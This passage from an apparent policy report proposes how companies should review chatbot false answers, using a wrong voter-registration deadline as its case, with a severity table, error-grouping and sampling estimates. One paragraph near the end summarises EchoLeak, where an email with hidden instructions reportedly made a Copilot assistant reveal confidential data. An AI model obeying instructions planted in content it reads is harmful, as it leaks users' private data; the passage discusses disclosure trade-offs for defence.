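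The entry on harm is the weakest, as it probably would be in a real report. The website could improve it by asking the election office how many people registered between October 6 and October 13. If the office counted 900, that would be a rough upper limit on how many people missed the deadline because they trusted the false date, although it would exclude anyone who learned they were too late and never applied.

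A voter should be able to read the main report in a few minutes. The full inputs and test results belong in an annex for engineers.

### Which failures need a full report?

A company needs severity levels to decide which false answers get a report like this. The OECD's form has five, from "hazard" to "disaster". MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* scores harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and adds measurable criteria to a classification by CSET. Dixon and Frase list the factors that matter but leave a rating system to later work.

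The levels below are a proposal based on these sources and the EU's categories of serious harm. The sources support the factors, such as the number of people affected and whether the harm is reversible, but the cut-off numbers are untested judgements.

| Level | Criteria (any one is enough) | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody suffered a substantial loss; or the company has already made the loss good | Log entry with the false statement, the truth, the date and the version; outsiders check a random sample |
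| 2 | Someone suffered a substantial loss that the company has not made good; or at least 1,000 people received a false answer about voting, health, law or money; or only luck prevented level 3 harm | Internal postmortem and published report; an outsider checks the records |
| 3 | Someone died or was seriously injured; or at least 100 people suffered a serious loss that nobody can undo, such as a lost vote; or a level 2 failure returned after the company reported it fixed | Outside review |

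If a failure meets the criteria for more than one level, the highest applies. An airline that quickly repays a passenger misled by an invented refund rule could keep the case at level 1. This rewards prompt repayment, but it could also let a company pay people off one by one without investigating. Repeated payments for the same error should move the case to level 2.

The voter's case is at level 2 because an estimated 2,800 people received the wrong deadline and at least two lost their vote. It would reach level 3 if 100 of them (one in 28) had lost their vote. The website's operator doesn't know whether that happened and has little incentive to find out. A sensible rule is to set the level using the upper end of any range, and to raise it if the company hasn't made a serious attempt to measure the harm within, say, 30 days.

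A fixed threshold will sometimes give a silly result, since 99 lost votes are hardly less serious than 100. But without one, the company would decide case by case whether to invite outsiders, and it would usually have a reason not to invite them.

### Grouping similar failures

The most practical objection to incident reviews is that there are too many false answers to check. Suppose a chatbot with a billion users answers a billion factual questions a week and 1% of the answers are false (both rates are invented). Checking the ten million false answers at one minute each would keep more than 4,000 people busy full time.

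Many of a system's wrong answers will contain the same error, so one review can cover them. According to act legal, the Commission lets providers of general-purpose models report similar incidents together if they meet the deadline for the earliest one. Internal reviews need the same condition, or a company could keep postponing its report to wait for more cases.

Deciding which failures are similar is hard at first because reviewers don't know the cause when the first complaint arrives. They have to start by grouping answers that make the same false statement, such as that one state's deadline is October 13. After the replays, they can regroup the answers by cause. If the search also returned old pages for two other states, all three errors belong in one review because one repair should fix them. If some of the October 13 answers came from the old page and others from the model's weights,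 the reviewers should split the group.

One review can cover a group of related errors, but the report should add up the harm from all of them. Otherwise a company could treat wrong deadlines in 20 states as 20 minor errors. Grouping can also hide a serious case among trivial ones. If a chatbot gives thousands of slightly wrong drug doses and one of them kills a patient, that death needs its own investigation.

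The company also has to find the groups. Random checks work well for common errors. If reviewers check 3,000 answers a week, they have about a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs in one answer in 1,000. For an error that occurs in one answer in 100,000, the chance is only about 3%. At a billion answers a week, that error would still produce 10,000 false answers weekly. A wrong deadline in one small state could easily be that rare, so even a company that samples its answers carefully needs complaints from users, clerks and journalists.

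Level 1 failures can stay in the log, and the company can publish totals by topic. Dixon and Frase warn that a compulsory system covering every issue and risk could be overwhelmed by reports. Publishing totals would avoid this and still show outsiders whether, for instance, voting errors were becoming more common.

### Privacy, trade secrets and attackers

False answers often occur in private conversations. The company can redact the logs it publishes, but removing names may not make them anonymous. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information from supposedly anonymized data. A question that mentions a small town, an age and a rare illness may identify the person who wrote it.

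The company can publish a paraphrase of the prompt instead of the original, after checking by replay that it produces the false answer about as often. If the false statement is about a named person, the public report shouldn't repeat it without that person's consent. "The chatbot falsely accused a man of a serious crime" is enough detail for other readers, and the man should receive the full version.

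Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding details about a wrong deadline. The system prompt may be sensitive, but the company can publish only the relevant lines. When investigators need the model itself, Ezell and colleagues suggest that they work on the company's premises or through a restricted interface. The report should list anything the company still withholds among the things investigators could not examine, so that readers can see how much is missing.

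Details about a weakness can also help attackers. In 2025 Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant, after researchers reported that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public notices left out the information needed to tell exactly why the attack worked. That made the attack harder to copy, but it also kept outsiders from judging whether the repair was adequate.

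Most factual failures carry less risk, but they do carry some. A propagandist who reads that a chatbot trusted an outdated county page learns something about what kind of page its search prefers. The company can withhold such details until the repair has passed its tests, if it sets a publication date and gives the details to the outside reviewer immediately. This risk never justifies a delay in telling people the right answer, because an attacker gains nothing from learning when voter registration closes.
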